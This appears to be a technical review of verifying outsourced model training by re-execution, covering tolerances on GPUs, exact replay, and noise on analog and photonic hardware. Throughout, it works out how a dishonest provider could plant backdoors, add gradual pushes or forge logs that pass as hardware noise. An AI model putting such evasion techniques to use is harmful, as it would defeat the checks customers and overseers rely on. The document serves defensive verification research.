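A dishonest provider might also keep the right data and alter the calculation. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, examined how much harm such a provider could do within the limits of honest error. Their system, AFTUNE, is for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune and run a model whose weights they aren't allowed to see. The company commits to the weights, the gradients and the activations, which are the intermediate values that each layer passes to the next. A sealed area of a processor, which the company can't interfere with, later re-runs small blocks of the work, each covering a few layers and a few steps.

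The team tested two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, and two vision models, DINOv2-Giant and ViT-Large. They expressed each error as a fraction of the quantity they were checking. An activation error of 0.01, for example, means that the discrepancy, treated as a vector, has 1% of the length of the full activation vector.

For activations, they searched for the smallest changes at the recorded points that would make the model give a different answer. In bfloat16, many of these changes were no larger than honest error, or close to it. No threshold could then catch the tampering without also rejecting honest results. Float32 reduced honest error by three to four orders of magnitude, which put even the smallest successful change well outside it. Jin and colleagues therefore treat float32 as the minimum for checking a model's answers. (They add that a provider would struggle to compute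 such a change in the time a customer waits for a reply, but they don't count that as a guarantee.)

By contrast, attacking the model through its weights required changes orders of magnitude larger than honest error, even in bfloat16. The team searched for the smallest change, spread over all the weights, that would either plant a backdoor, so that a secret trigger produces a chosen wrong answer, or make the model get one particular example wrong. The search had to succeed on only one example, so a useful attack would need even larger changes. Two published methods of planting backdoors, BadEdit and Concept-ROT, also left large deviations in the altered layers of Llama-3.1-8B.

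The difference has a lot to do with how honest errors arise. The model recalculates its activations from scratch on every pass and rounds them in every layer, and a single rounding in bfloat16 can be off by as much as 0.4%. Weights carry over from one step to the next, so the verifier starts from the logged weights and recalculates only the update. Any error in the gradient is multiplied by the learning rate, which was 0.00001 for the language models, before it reaches the weights. The attacks also differ. An attack on the activations needs to change only one answer, and it can do so just before the output, where the change has few layers left to pass through. The smallest successful changes were mostly in the later layers.

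The error for weights is measured as a fraction of all the weights, but a verifier of training needs to judge the update, so the result is less reassuring than it looks. If an update changes the weights by one part in 10,000, a tolerance of that size would accept a log with no update at all. Unlike a log that contains only weights, AFTUNE has some protection against this, because the provider must also supply matching activations and gradients for every step, and calculating those is most of the work of training.

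Jin and colleagues also compared honest error with changes made all at once. In Su and colleagues' experiments, the provider instead added a small push at each attacked step, and on ResNet-152 this succeeded more often than not. Both findings can hold because re-execution starts from the logged checkpoint, which already contains the earlier pushes, so the verifier measures only the latest one. If a harmful change is 1,000 times larger than the tolerance, 1,000 pushes in the same direction could add up to it, unless honest training undid them along the way. A wide gap between honest error and a harmful change therefore limits how quickly a provider can do damage, but it may not prevent the damage.

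### A separate tolerance for each operation

Errors have less room to build up in smaller pieces of the calculation, so checking those pieces separately allows a tighter tolerance. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) checks individual operators, such as one matrix multiplication. A modern network contains thousands of these operators. *TAO* verifies a model's answers in float32 and only suggests extending the method to training, but it is unusually useful here because the team widened the tolerance in stages and recorded both kinds of error.

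To set the tolerances, they ran 50 inputs through each model on four types of GPU and compared the output of every operator between each pair of GPUs. They recorded the distribution of the discrepancies, from smallest to largest, took the worst case at each point, and multiplied it by a safety factor of 3. To pass, an operator's discrepancies have to stay under the limit at every point in the distribution, so an attacker can't use the allowance for a few large discrepancies to make all of them large.

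As an alternative to measuring tolerances, the team calculated bounds on each operator's rounding error under the official standard for floating-point arithmetic. One bound assumes that all rounding errors go in the same direction, while the other assumes that they partly cancel out and holds with a probability of at least 99.93%. These bounds need no measurements, but on transformers they were typically 100 to 1,000 times looser than the measured tolerances.

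The attacker in the tests knew all the limits and could alter the output of every operator. It tried to raise the score of a chosen wrong answer above that of the model's original answer. The table shows results for the easiest fifth of the targets, whose scores started closest to the original answer's. The first three columns give the average share of the gap that attacks closed when the measured tolerance was 1, 2 or 3 times its original size. No attack succeeded at those settings. The last two columns give success rates under the calculated bounds.

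| Model | Gap closed, ×1 | Gap closed, ×2 | Gap closed, ×3 | Success, errors partly cancel | Success, errors all add up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 0% | 58.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 4.0% | 8.0% | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.2% | 7.9% | 11% | 2.4% | 12.6% |

Yao and colleagues made 1,250 attempts on each model under the measured tolerances. They also ran 1,000 honest inputs at each setting and saw no false accusations. On these GPUs, the original tolerance was therefore wide enough for honest provers, and tripling it was still safe.

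But the attacks closed more of the gap as the tolerance loosened, almost in proportion. A straight-line extrapolation from three points, which Yao and colleagues don't make, suggests that the average attack would close the whole gap at about 25 times the original tolerance on ResNet-152 and somewhat under 30 times on Qwen3-8B. Progress probably slows at looser tolerances, though. On BERT-large, failed attacks under the calculated bound with partial cancellation closed 8.9% of the gap, only about 30 times as much as under the original tolerance, although the calculated bounds were hundreds of times looser. Even so, the last column shows that a loose enough tolerance lets attacks through, and that how loose it must be varies widely between models. ResNet-152 looked more vulnerable than BERT-large under the measured tolerances but resisted every attack under the loosest bound.

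These figures apply to honest errors that the team kept small by fixing the random seeds and using deterministic methods wherever the software could. This slowed Qwen3-8B by only 0.3%. Most operators then differed between GPUs by around 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵. New chips or software could push honest errors past the published limits, and the limits would then need to be remeasured.

### Replaying the arithmetic exactly

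On digital hardware, the verifier can also try to do without a tolerance by replaying steps exactly, as Liu and Sharma did. This is difficult because the prover and verifier may have different GPUs, which can produce different results. Two approaches have made progress on this problem, one by removing the differences during training and the other by reproducing them afterwards.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) takes the first approach. Both sides calculate with 64-bit numbers but round to 32 bits after every layer. Results from different GPUs differ only in the last few digits of the 64-bit numbers, so rounding nearly always removes the difference and the next layer starts from identical values.

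Rounding fails to make the trainer's and auditor's results match when a value falls close to the point where rounding switches direction. If they round to whole numbers, for example, a trainer who gets 2.4999 rounds to 2, while an auditor who gets 2.5001 rounds to 3. Their models diverge from then on. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded such values, and the auditor copies the decision. The log has to leave out values close to a whole number. If the trainer gets 3.0001 and rounds down to 3, an auditor who gets 2.9999 and also rounds down will end up with 2.

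The method works only if GPUs disagree by less than the gap between neighbouring rounded values. This was true for standard types of layer, calculated in 64 bits and rounded to 32. The team trained ResNet-50 from scratch on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 117 million weights, using three types of GPU. The trainer and the auditor finished with identical weights for every pairing of GPUs. Without the log, rounding was not enough to make the weights match.

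The trainer took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and the auditor took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. Storage was a bigger burden. The compressed log for ResNet-50 took up 96 megabytes per step, which I calculate would come to about 7.5 terabytes over the 78,200 steps of a 100-epoch run, based on the paper's figures. Almost all of the log was unnecessary, because the auditor needed only about 25 of the roughly 456 million values logged per step. With coarser rounding, the auditor needed none, and the model's accuracy didn't change.

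A dishonest trainer could tamper with the log. A trainer who knew which GPU the auditor would use could find the n values that fall near a switching point and choose the direction for each, which would give a choice of 2ⁿ slightly different models. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this attack is weak because all of these models come from the agreed data and settings, and they differ less than models trained on the same data in a different order. The researchers leave a full analysis to future work.

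In the second approach, the prover trains as usual and the verifier imitates the prover's chip. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, worked out how the matrix-multiplication units in NVIDIA's GPUs round and add. They fed the units specially chosen numbers and inferred from the results the order of the additions, how many digits the units keep along the way and how they treat the leftover digits. Ampere chips add 16 products in two stages, while the later Hopper chips add them all at once and keep an extra binary digit. The team then wrote a program that does the same arithmetic on an ordinary processor, and it matched the GPUs in every digit on 100,000 random multiplications. They haven't yet built it into a complete model, and it doesn't cover other operations that training needs, such as convolutions.

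*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) describes a program that reproduced a complete model's computations, but only while the model was producing output. The program imitates several NVIDIA GPUs and matched every intermediate value it checked in Qwen3-4B, including 71 million in one attention block, the part of a transformer that relates words to one another. The verifier needs the prover's records of hardware, software and batch sizes, because the discrepancies can otherwise be large. Changing only the software version altered one model's internal values by 1% to 5%.

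Training is harder to reproduce. Some GPU programs let parallel calculations add their results to a running total as soon as they finish, so the order of addition depends on timing and can't be recreated from the settings. Cankaya found this in only a few of the programs for producing output, but it also occurs in common software for calculating gradients. Developers can replace these programs with deterministic ones, and some leading laboratories already prefer to, because it makes training more stable and easier to reproduce.

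### Why exact replay needs repeatable errors

A digital chip's rounding error depends only on the inputs and the order of the operations. Cankaya found that cards of the same GPU model, rented from two companies, gave identical results down to the last digit. Someone who knows the inputs and the order can therefore recreate the error along with the answer. Even additions done in order of arrival could be repeated from a record of that order.

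An imitation of an analog chip could reproduce the chip's typical amount of noise but not the particular noise values from one run. The prover could record those values by logging every output of the chip, but the verifier would then be copying the prover's results rather than checking them.

Logged rounding decisions don't depend on repeatable errors in the same way, because they only need the errors to be small, but they would still be of little use. Suppose, for illustration, that the noise in each run has a standard deviation of one-tenth of the gap between neighbouring rounded values. Two honest runs would then round about 11% of values differently. GPT-2's log contains some 92 million values per step, so the auditor would have to copy about 10 million decisions at every step instead of about 20. A dishonest prover could make each of those decisions freely, and together they would give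 it much the same room to forge a proof as a wide tolerance. Coarser rounding would reduce the number of decisions but would soon ruin the calculation. If the noise were 1% of the range of values, a gap ten times as wide as the noise would leave only about ten different values to calculate with.

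## How much wider must the tolerance be on analog and photonic hardware?

How much wider the tolerance must be depends mainly on where the hardware stores the model's weights. If a photonic chip only multiplies numbers while a digital computer stores the weights, two honest versions of the same update might differ by roughly 1% to 7% of the update's length. If training changes the weights by sending electrical pulses to analog memory devices, the gap can be 40% of the update's length or several times that length. In 32-bit arithmetic, single operations on different GPUs typically disagree by 0.001% or less, so the tolerance may have to be from several hundred to several hundred thousand times wider. These are estimates from measurements of individual components. Nobody appears to have re-executed a logged training run on analog or photonic hardware and published how far apart the results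 were.

### Multiplying with currents and light

Much of training is multiplying matrices by vectors, which means calculating many weighted sums of the same inputs. An analog memory array does this with a grid of wires and a small device at each crossing. Each device's conductance (how easily it lets current through) represents a weight, and the voltage on its row represents an input, so the total current in each column is one weighted sum. With inputs of 0.2 and 0.1 and conductances of 3 and 5, a column carries 0.2 × 3 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.1. All the columns produce their sums at once. Conductance can't be negative, so engineers represent a signed weight as the difference between two devices' conductances. Converters turn digital inputs into voltages and turn output currents back into digital numbers.

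*A native signed incoherent photonic matrix core on thin-film lithium niobate* (Ren, Zheng et al., 2026) describes a photonic chip that does the same job with a 16-by-16 grid of weights. The brightness of a beam represents an input. Each weight is an interferometer, a component that divides light between two outputs in an adjustable proportion, and detectors measure the output. Brightness can't be negative either, so each input travels on two wavelengths, one for its positive part and one for its negative part, and the chip's electronics subtract one detector reading from another.

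### Where training can use them

The most cautious arrangement uses the hardware for calculation, mostly multiplication, and leaves the weight updates to a digital computer. Ren and colleagues trained a two-layer classifier this way. Their chip did the multiplications for producing the network's answers, carrying errors back through the layers, and forming the gradient. It also applied the nonlinear function that follows a layer's multiplications and calculated the error at the output. A controller then averaged the gradients and set the new weights. According to *Roadmap on Neuromorphic Photonics* (2025), other photonic designs get the gradient by sending an error signal backwards through the chip and measuring the light's brightness along the way.

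Wang, Müller and colleagues (2024) used optics for a narrower task in *Streamlined optical training of large-scale modern deep learning architectures*. Their method multiplies the error at the network's output by a fixed random matrix and sends the result directly to each layer, in place of the usual backward pass. Laser light does the multiplication by scattering through a disordered material in front of a camera. A GPU stores the weights and does the rest of the computation.

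Memory arrays can also hold the weights during training. To update a weight, an electrical pulse raises or lowers a device's conductance by a small step. *Making Analog Training Scale* (Wu, Gokmen and colleagues, 2026) simulates a design in which the array does the forward and backward multiplications and a digital processor calculates the gradient. The processor saves up small changes until they add up to at least one step, then sends the pulses without checking their effect. *In-memory Training on Analog Devices with Limited Conductance States* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the array also calculates the gradient. Random pulse trains run along its rows and columns, and a weight changes wherever two pulses coincide.

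Some hardware is too poorly understood for anyone to calculate its gradient. *Inverse-designed meta processing units for multi-task near-field photonic computing* (2026) deals with this by nudging all 64 of a model's adjustable values up or down at random, measuring the result, then measuring again with every nudge reversed. The difference between the two results indicates which way to adjust the values. Each step takes two measurements, whereas testing the values one by one would take at least 128.

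### Four kinds of error

Hardware researchers usually report how far an analog result is from the correct answer, but a verifier needs to know how much results differ between runs. A chip that always returned 1.05 instead of 1 would be 5% wrong but perfectly repeatable. Ren and colleagues report both error and repeatability. Their chip multiplied pairs of numbers with a precision of 8.2 bits, or about 300 distinguishable levels across its range. When they held the settings fixed for two hours, its output had a standard deviation of only 0.05%.

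That remaining variation includes fresh noise, which differs on every run. Calibration can't remove it, although averaging repeated runs reduces it. Fresh noise is much larger when pulses change the weights. Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Analog In-memory Training on General Non-ideal Resistive Elements*, put the random variation in a device's response at roughly 5% to 100% of the intended step. Wu, Gokmen and colleagues list a wider range, from 22% to 500%, in models that researchers had fitted to measurements of real devices:

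| Device | Random variation per pulse | Fixed variation in step size between devices | Nominal number of levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitor array | 30% | 10% | 400 |
| Lithium electrochemical memory | 30% | 10% | 1,000 |
| Metal-oxide electrochemical memory | 200% | 10% | 7,089 |
| Phase-change memory | 60% | 20% | 200 |
| Hafnium-oxide resistive memory, first fit | 500% | 20% | 1,481 |
| Hafnium-oxide resistive memory, second fit | 375% | 30% | 1,000 |
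| Resistive memory array, improved material | 42% | 78% | 21 |
| Resistive memory array, standard material | 22% | 71% | 4 |

A variation of 200% means the random part of a typical step is twice the intended step. If the variation is normally distributed, nearly a third of the pulses move the weight the wrong way. Part of the irregularity is predictable, because a device's response also depends on its present conductance. Dupuis, Renaudineau and colleagues saw both effects when they sent repeated identical pulses to 1,189 phase-change devices and 1,268 memristors, a kind of resistive memory (*Local learning with imperfect analog synapses*, 2026).

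The table's third column shows manufacturing errors. These largely cancel if the verifier reruns the training on the prover's own chip, but count in full on another chip unless the verifier can correct for them. Wang, Müller and colleagues' optical processor is an extreme case because the structure of its scattering material determines its random matrix, so a second unit would have an unrelated matrix. The verifier would need the original unit or a measurement of its matrix, which can have about two trillion entries.

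The choice of chip matters more when training is done on the hardware itself. *Metadevices that compute* (2026) presents this approach as a way to avoid the mismatch between a real chip and its software model, because the measured gradients reflect the chip as built. The training log therefore reflects that particular chip's imperfections.

Writing weights into an array causes an error that stays fixed until the next write. Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees*, use a formula that Le Gallo and colleagues had fitted to a 64-core phase-change chip. For a weight W in a column whose largest weight is W_max, the standard deviation of the error is

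σ = c₀·W_max + c₁·|W| + c₂·|W|² / W_max + c₃·|W|³ / W_max²

For larger weights, the four constants are 0.012, 0.245, −0.54 and 0.40. A weight half of W_max then has an error of 0.012 + 0.1225 − 0.135 + 0.05 ≈ 0.05 times W_max, or 10% of its value. With the constants for smaller weights, a weight one-tenth of W_max has an error of 30% of its value.

Errors in writing weights to the hardware are a serious problem for re-execution, which begins by loading a checkpoint. If loading puts the weights off by 10% and the update being checked changes them by 1%, the verifier starts with a discrepancy ten times as large as the update. Reading the loaded weights back and comparing only the changes would remove most of this discrepancy, but the readings are noisy too, and the new gradient would come from a slightly different model. The verifier could also alternate pulses and readings until each device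 was close to its target. That takes too much time and energy at every training step, but may be practical for loading a few checkpoints.

The date of the re-execution matters because the hardware can drift. Ren and colleagues detected no drift in two hours. Wang, Müller and colleagues fed their optical processor the same inputs for 20 hours and found that its outputs at the end had a correlation of about 0.973 with those at the start. For two vectors of equal length whose elements average zero, a correlation of ρ means the distance between them is √(2(1 − ρ)) times their length, which here is √0.054 ≈ 23%. The amount of noise can also change. Wang, Borras and colleagues (2025) write in *Variance-Aware Noisy Training* that the noise level rarely stays constant even in a laboratory, because of temperature and electrical interference, and that it differs between units. One calibration may therefore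 not be enough.

The remaining error comes from the converters, which round every value to one of a limited number of levels. Rounding alone is repeatable, since the same current always gives the same number, but noise alters the value before it is rounded. In the simulator that Wu, Gokmen and colleagues used, a 9-bit output converter has steps of about 0.4% of its maximum reading, while the default output noise has a standard deviation of 0.5%. Two readings of the same sum would therefore often round to different levels.

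### The noise ratio

To compare hardware, it helps to measure noise against the update that the verifier is checking. Write a logged update as u + n, where u is the noise-free update and n is the noise from that run. The noise ratio is

r = length of n / length of u

Re-execution produces u + n′, with new noise n′, so the residual is n − n′. If the noises are independent and equally large, their squared lengths add, and the distance between the runs is about √2 × r times the length of u. With r = 0.3, two honest runs differ by about 42% of the length of u, so the tolerance must be at least that wide. This estimate covers only fresh noise, and a different chip or a long delay would add to the distance.

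The number of weights cancels out of r. If each of N weights has a typical error of ε and a typical change of m, the noise has length ε√N and the update has length m√N, which makes r = ε / m. A network with 270,000 weights, such as ResNet-20, has noise of length 520ε, and one with four times as many weights has twice that. The absolute tolerance has to grow with the network even though r stays the same. (In a large network, the length of independent noise also barely varies from run to run, so the tolerance wouldn't need much margin if the verifier knew r exactly.)

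For hardware that only multiplies, r depends on how much of the chip's range the gradient uses. If each gradient value carries fresh noise of 0.05% of the range, as in Ren and colleagues' two-hour test, r is 0.5% when typical gradient values are 10% of the range and 5% when they are 1%. Gradients usually shrink as training converges, so r tends to rise towards the end of a run unless the system rescales the gradients before the noise enters.

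A gradient can also be much smaller than the terms added to produce it, because examples in a batch pull the same weight in opposite directions. Wu, Gokmen and colleagues give the example of adding +10.0 and −9.9 to get 0.1. With independent noise of 1% in each term, the error in the sum would be about 0.14, which is larger than the sum itself. They found substantial cancellation in all six types of weight matrix in a small transformer, which is one reason they calculate gradients digitally.

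Where pulses change the weights, r depends on how many pulses each weight receives. Let c be the random variation per pulse as a fraction of the step. After n pulses in the same direction, the weight has moved n steps and picked up noise of c√n steps, so r = c / √n. For lithium electrochemical memory, r is 30% after one pulse and 3% after 100. Pulses in opposite directions cancel each other's movement but not their noise. With a pulses up and b down,

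r = c · √(a + b) / |a − b|

and 60 pulses up with 40 down give r = c / 2, or 15% for the same memory. Checking a longer stretch of training can therefore reduce r, but only if the weights keep moving in a consistent direction.

A device with finer steps can be less repeatable. The noise in one pulse is about the same, 0.0006, in both types of electrochemical memory, but the metal-oxide type's steps are only a seventh as large. It therefore needs about seven pulses to move a weight as far as the lithium type does in one. Over that distance, its r is 75%, compared with 30% for the lithium type.

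Letting the array form its own updates adds another source of randomness. Li and colleagues show that the variance of the resulting error is proportional to the learning rate times the smallest step, so its standard deviation is proportional to the square root of the learning rate. The update is proportional to the learning rate. Cutting the rate to a quarter therefore halves the noise but cuts the update to a quarter, which doubles this part of r. The prover could log the pulse trains and let the verifier replay them, but the devices would still respond differently.

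Noise affects the update more simply when training uses random nudges. Both sides can recreate the nudges from a logged seed, so only the difference between the two measurements is uncertain. If the true difference is 0.01 and each reading has a random error of 0.005, the measured difference is off by about 0.007, and r is 70%. The noise changes how far the weights move along the logged pattern, and occasionally reverses their direction, but they still move only along that pattern.

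### Digital and analog errors on one scale

The table below applies these formulas to the published figures. The last column converts each relative gap into an absolute distance for an update of length 2. The values are estimates for simplified cases, and none comes from re-executing an update.

| Hardware and assumption | Noise ratio r | Gap between two honest runs, relative to the update | Gap for an update of length 2 |
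|---|---|---|---|
| Photonic multiplication, gradient at 10% of range | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.014 |
| Photonic multiplication, gradient at 1% of range | 5% | 7% | 0.14 |
| Optical error signal, repeated after 20 hours | 16% | 23% | 0.46 |
| Lithium electrochemical memory, one pulse per changed weight | 30% | 42% | 0.85 |
| Phase-change memory, one pulse | 60% | 85% | 1.7 |
| Metal-oxide electrochemical memory, one pulse | 200% | 280% | 5.7 |
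| Hafnium-oxide resistive memory (first fit), one pulse | 500% | 710% | 14 |

The third row is calculated as if drift were fresh noise, and it covers only the weights that receive the optical signal directly. In the last two rows, the distance between honest runs is greater than the length of the update.

The digital figure of 0.001% comes from Yao and colleagues' comparison of individual operators, which is the closest published GPU result to a relative error of this kind. Most GPU measurements are absolute distances between weights, and converting them to relative errors requires the length of the update. If a training step moved the weights by 0.01, Suliman and colleagues' float32 error of 10⁻⁶ would be 0.01% of the update, and their worst bfloat16 error, 6 × 10⁻⁴, would be 6%. In that case, a good photonic multiplier might need no wider a tolerance than some 16-bit digital training, but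 pulsed memory would still need a much wider one.

Good accuracy is weak evidence that a run is repeatable, because later training steps can correct earlier errors. For the same reason, designers have little need to reduce r for training alone. Wang, Müller and colleagues simulated a random matrix that drifted until its outputs had a correlation of only 0.54 with the original ones, and a small classifier of handwritten digits still ended up about as accurate as before. A verifier who repeated an early step at the end of that run would get an error signal that differed from the logged one by 96% of its length. In Dupuis and colleagues' simulations, which replayed their measurements of memristors, a purpose-built training method reached 84.9% accuracy on photographs of house numbers, while standard backpropagation reached 31.5%.

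### How large are the models, and has anyone repeated a run?

Wu, Gokmen and colleagues surveyed training on analog memory, counting only networks that kept all their multiplication weights in analog arrays. The largest one trained on physical hardware dates from 2018 and had about 205,000 weights, fewer than ResNet-20. Earlier simulations had reached 34 million weights, and their own simulation reached 123.5 million, for a language model trained on 2.4 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

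Most photonic training is smaller still. Ren and colleagues' classifier learned the XOR function, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, from 200 noisy examples and got 94% right. *GHz spiking neuromorphic photonic chip with in-situ training* (2025) reports a chip with four input and four output neurons that learned to distinguish images of four letters. *Photonic convolutional neural network with pre-trained in situ training* (2026) describes a larger design with 1,796 adjustable values, but it has only been simulated, and most of its training is digital.

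The exception is Wang, Müller and colleagues' language model, which has 1.07 billion weights. About 330 million of those weights received the optical signal directly. The run took about 20 hours, compared with two for ordinary backpropagation in the same configuration, and the model could consider only 24 tokens at a time. Optics performed one step of the calculation, so the result is weak evidence of how repeatable a large model would be if analog hardware performed most of it.

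Many photonic systems don't need a wider tolerance. According to *Beyond Silicon* (2026), developers still mostly train the model digitally and then transfer the weights to the chip. A proof of that training needs only a digital tolerance, because the photonic hardware is used only after the training log ends.

No one appears to have measured a re-execution tolerance for a full analog or photonic training run, or published how much complete updates vary when repeated from the same checkpoint. The nearest results are the 20-hour optical test, Ren and colleagues' two-hour test, and the pulse measurements on single devices. Ren and colleagues also ran the same matrix operation 60 times in a row and found little loss of precision, with 9.84 bits on average and 9.64 in the last cycle. However, they measured the error against the correct answer and did no training between cycles. Wu, Gokmen and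 colleagues ran each of their main simulations once and acknowledge that they didn't quantify the variation between runs.

Researchers could fill the gap with existing hardware. They could save a checkpoint, run the same few training steps from it a hundred times on one chip, and record the distances between the resulting weights. Repeating the test a week later would show the effect of drift, and repeating it on a second chip would show how much wider the tolerance must be when the verifier can't use the prover's own hardware.

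## When does a fabricated update pass as hardware noise?

A fabricated update passes the distance check when it is no further from the true update than ordinary hardware noise would put an honest one. If the noise in one run is as large as the update (a noise ratio r of 1), a prover can log no change in the weights and look no worse than an honest prover. If the verifier sets the tolerance at three times the typical gap between honest runs, logging no change passes once r reaches about 0.24. Photonic chips that only multiply should stay below 0.24. Most of the memory devices that train by electrical pulses are above it, at least when each weight gets a single pulse.

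These thresholds are original calculations that nobody appears to have published before. They assume that the noise is independent from run to run and spread evenly over the weights, which is only partly true of real hardware.

### The longest error that noise can hide

Let the true update, meaning the change in the weights that noise-free training would produce, have a length of 1. The distance between two honest runs is then, as before,

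honest gap = √(r² + r²) = √2 · r

This follows from Pythagoras's theorem, which applies because two independent noises are almost perpendicular in a network with many weights. ResNet-20 has 270,000 weights, so the noise's component along any direction fixed in advance is typically 1/√270,000 of its length, or about 1/520.

Now suppose that a dishonest prover logs an update with no hardware noise but with a deliberate error of length e. The prover might have calculated it on a digital computer, or simply made it up. The verifier's noise has nothing to do with that error, so

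dishonest gap = √(e² + r²)

This is no longer than the honest gap when e² + r² ≤ 2r², which simplifies to

e ≤ r

In effect, the prover has replaced its own share of the noise with an error it chose. With r = 0.3, two honest runs differ by 0.42. A deliberate error of 0.3 produces the same gap, and one of 0.2 produces a gap of only 0.36, so the dishonest log can show a smaller gap than an honest one would.

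A real verifier needs some margin, because a tolerance equal to the typical honest gap would reject about half of all honest updates. If the verifier knew r precisely, 1% of slack would be ample for a network with 270,000 weights, because the honest gap would vary by only about 0.14% between runs. But r changes with temperature, from chip to chip, and during training. Even for GPUs, Yao and colleagues multiplied their measured tolerances by 3.

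If the verifier multiplies the honest gap by a safety factor s, the tolerance is δ = s · √2 · r, and a deliberate error passes when

e ≤ r · √(2s² − 1)

A factor of 3 therefore lets the prover hide an error 4.1 times as long as the noise. If the prover's dishonest updates come from noisy hardware, the gap is √(e² + 2r²), which is always longer than the honest gap. Such a prover can't hide any error without a margin, but with a factor of 3 it can hide an error of up to 4r.

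### A log with no training in it

The simplest fabrication is to log the same weights twice. The whole of the true update is then missing, so e = 1, and the log passes when

r ≥ 1 / √(2s² − 1)

With no margin, the threshold is r = 1. It falls to 0.53 for a safety factor of 1.5, to 0.38 for a factor of 2 and to 0.24 for a factor of 3. The near-zero-update attack on GPUs needs a false learning rate to keep the re-executed update small. In this attack, the gap fits inside the tolerance even if the verifier requires the honest learning rate and gets a full-length update.

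A thief needs the weights to move, because the log has to end at the stolen model. If a made-up step has length a and points in a direction unrelated to the true update, its error is √(1 + a²). It passes when

a ≤ √((2s² − 1) · r² − 1)

With a safety factor of 3, each made-up step can be up to 73% as long as an honest update when r = 0.3, and up to four times as long when r = 1. At r = 1, a forged log could therefore reach the stolen weights in fewer stretches than honest training would need to cover the same distance.

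A verifier who could calculate the noise-free update digitally would do somewhat better. Only the logged update would contain noise, so the honest gap would be r and the dishonest gap would be e. A deliberate error would pass when e ≤ s · r, so an unchanged checkpoint would pass from r = 1 with no margin or from r = 1/3 with a factor of 3. The exact reference therefore helps only when there is a margin. Averaging ten re-executions on the noisy hardware would do nearly as well, as an unchanged checkpoint would pass from r = 0.32 with the same factor of 3.

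The remedy that Fang and colleagues tested on GPUs caps the gap between the two updates at the length of the shorter one, so an unchanged checkpoint, whose update has zero length, always fails. The cap also restricts the angle between the updates, which a plain distance test does not. However, the gap between two honest noisy updates, √2 · r, stays below their length, √(1 + r²), only while r is less than 1. On noisier hardware, the verifier would have to raise the cap or reject honest provers.

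### Which hardware falls on which side?

The next table applies the thresholds to the noise ratios estimated earlier from published measurements. For memory devices, it assumes one pulse per changed weight.

| Hardware | Noise ratio r | Longest error hidden with a safety factor of 3 | Unchanged checkpoint passes with no margin? | With a factor of 3? | With a factor of 3 and an exact reference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
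| Photonic multiplication, gradient at 10% of range | 0.5% | 2.1% of the update | No | No | No |
| Photonic multiplication, gradient at 1% of range | 5% | 21% | No | No | No |
| Optical error signal, repeated after 20 hours | 16% | 66% | No | No | No |
| Lithium electrochemical memory | 30% | 124% | No | Yes | No |
| Phase-change memory | 60% | 247% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Metal-oxide electrochemical memory | 200% | 825% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
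| Hafnium-oxide resistive memory (first fit) | 500% | 2,060% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

More pulses in the same direction would lower r. Getting r below 0.24 takes two pulses per weight for lithium memory, seven for phase-change memory, about 70 for metal-oxide memory and more than 400 for the hafnium-oxide device. Many designs won't send that many between checkpoints. For instance, the design that Wu, Gokmen and colleagues simulated sends a pulse as soon as the saved-up changes amount to one step.

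The higher thresholds would hardly matter if hardware this noisy couldn't train a useful model. Research on digital training with very coarse numbers gives some idea of how much noise training can tolerate. In *FP4 All the Way*, Chmiel, Fishman and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 4-bit numbers, rounding gradients up or down at random so that the errors averaged out to zero. They calculated that training becomes less effective when the noise exceeds 1/√3, or about 58%, of the gradient's length. On a toy problem, training almost matched full precision at half that noise level, slowed at that level and stalled at twice that level. In a language model with 60 million weights, switching to more precise gradients after 1,000 steps closed the gap with ordinary training.

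If the same limit held for analog chips, a verifier with no margin would reject unchanged checkpoints wherever training still worked well. With a safety factor of 3, the verifier could accept them, because r could be anywhere between 0.24 and 0.58.

Some pulsed memory seems able to train well beyond that limit. Wu, Gokmen and colleagues simulated a small eight-block transformer learning to predict the text of Shakespeare. Its final loss was 1.88 with metal-oxide memory, 1.86 with lithium memory and 1.84 with digital training. With phase-change memory the loss was worse, at 2.79, even though that device's noise ratio is less than a third of the metal-oxide device's. These were single runs, and the devices differ in other ways, but a high r per pulse evidently doesn't prevent good training. Chmiel and colleagues calculated their limit for the progress made in one step at the best learning rate,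 whereas errors in small pulses can average out over many steps. A developer could therefore have good reasons to choose hardware on which a verifier can't distinguish training from no training by distance alone.

### Small errors that add up

Noise and a deliberate error of the same length may be indistinguishable in one update, but they affect the finished model very differently. Independent errors point in unrelated directions and largely cancel, so after T steps their combined length is √T times that of a single error. Errors that always point the same way add up to T times the length of one. If each error is a tenth as long as an update, then after 10,000 steps the noise has moved the model by 10 update lengths and the deliberate error has moved it by 1,000.

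A patient prover can stay far below the e ≤ r limit. Suppose the prover trains honestly on noisy hardware but adds a push at each step that is only a hundredth as long as the noise. Each push lengthens the gap by 0.0025%, much less than the gap's natural variation of 0.14%. But after 10,000 steps, the pushes have moved the model as far as all the noise has. As with the gradual tampering on GPUs, no single check reveals the total shift.

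Digital training shows the same contrast between errors that average out and errors that don't. According to Chmiel and colleagues, random rounding lets the loss keep falling for much of training, while always rounding to the nearest value adds a persistent bias that keeps the loss above a certain level.

Later training steps can correct earlier errors, so they should counteract a deliberate change to the weights that raises the loss. They would do little to counteract a change that hardly affects the loss on the training data, which is the kind a prover planting a hidden behaviour would look for.

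### Should checkpoints be further apart?

On GPUs, a short checkpoint interval k helped the verifier by allowing a tighter tolerance. When noise is heavy, the verifier has a reason to use a longer interval. The noise in one step can be as large as the update, but several steps together may move the weights much further than the noise does.

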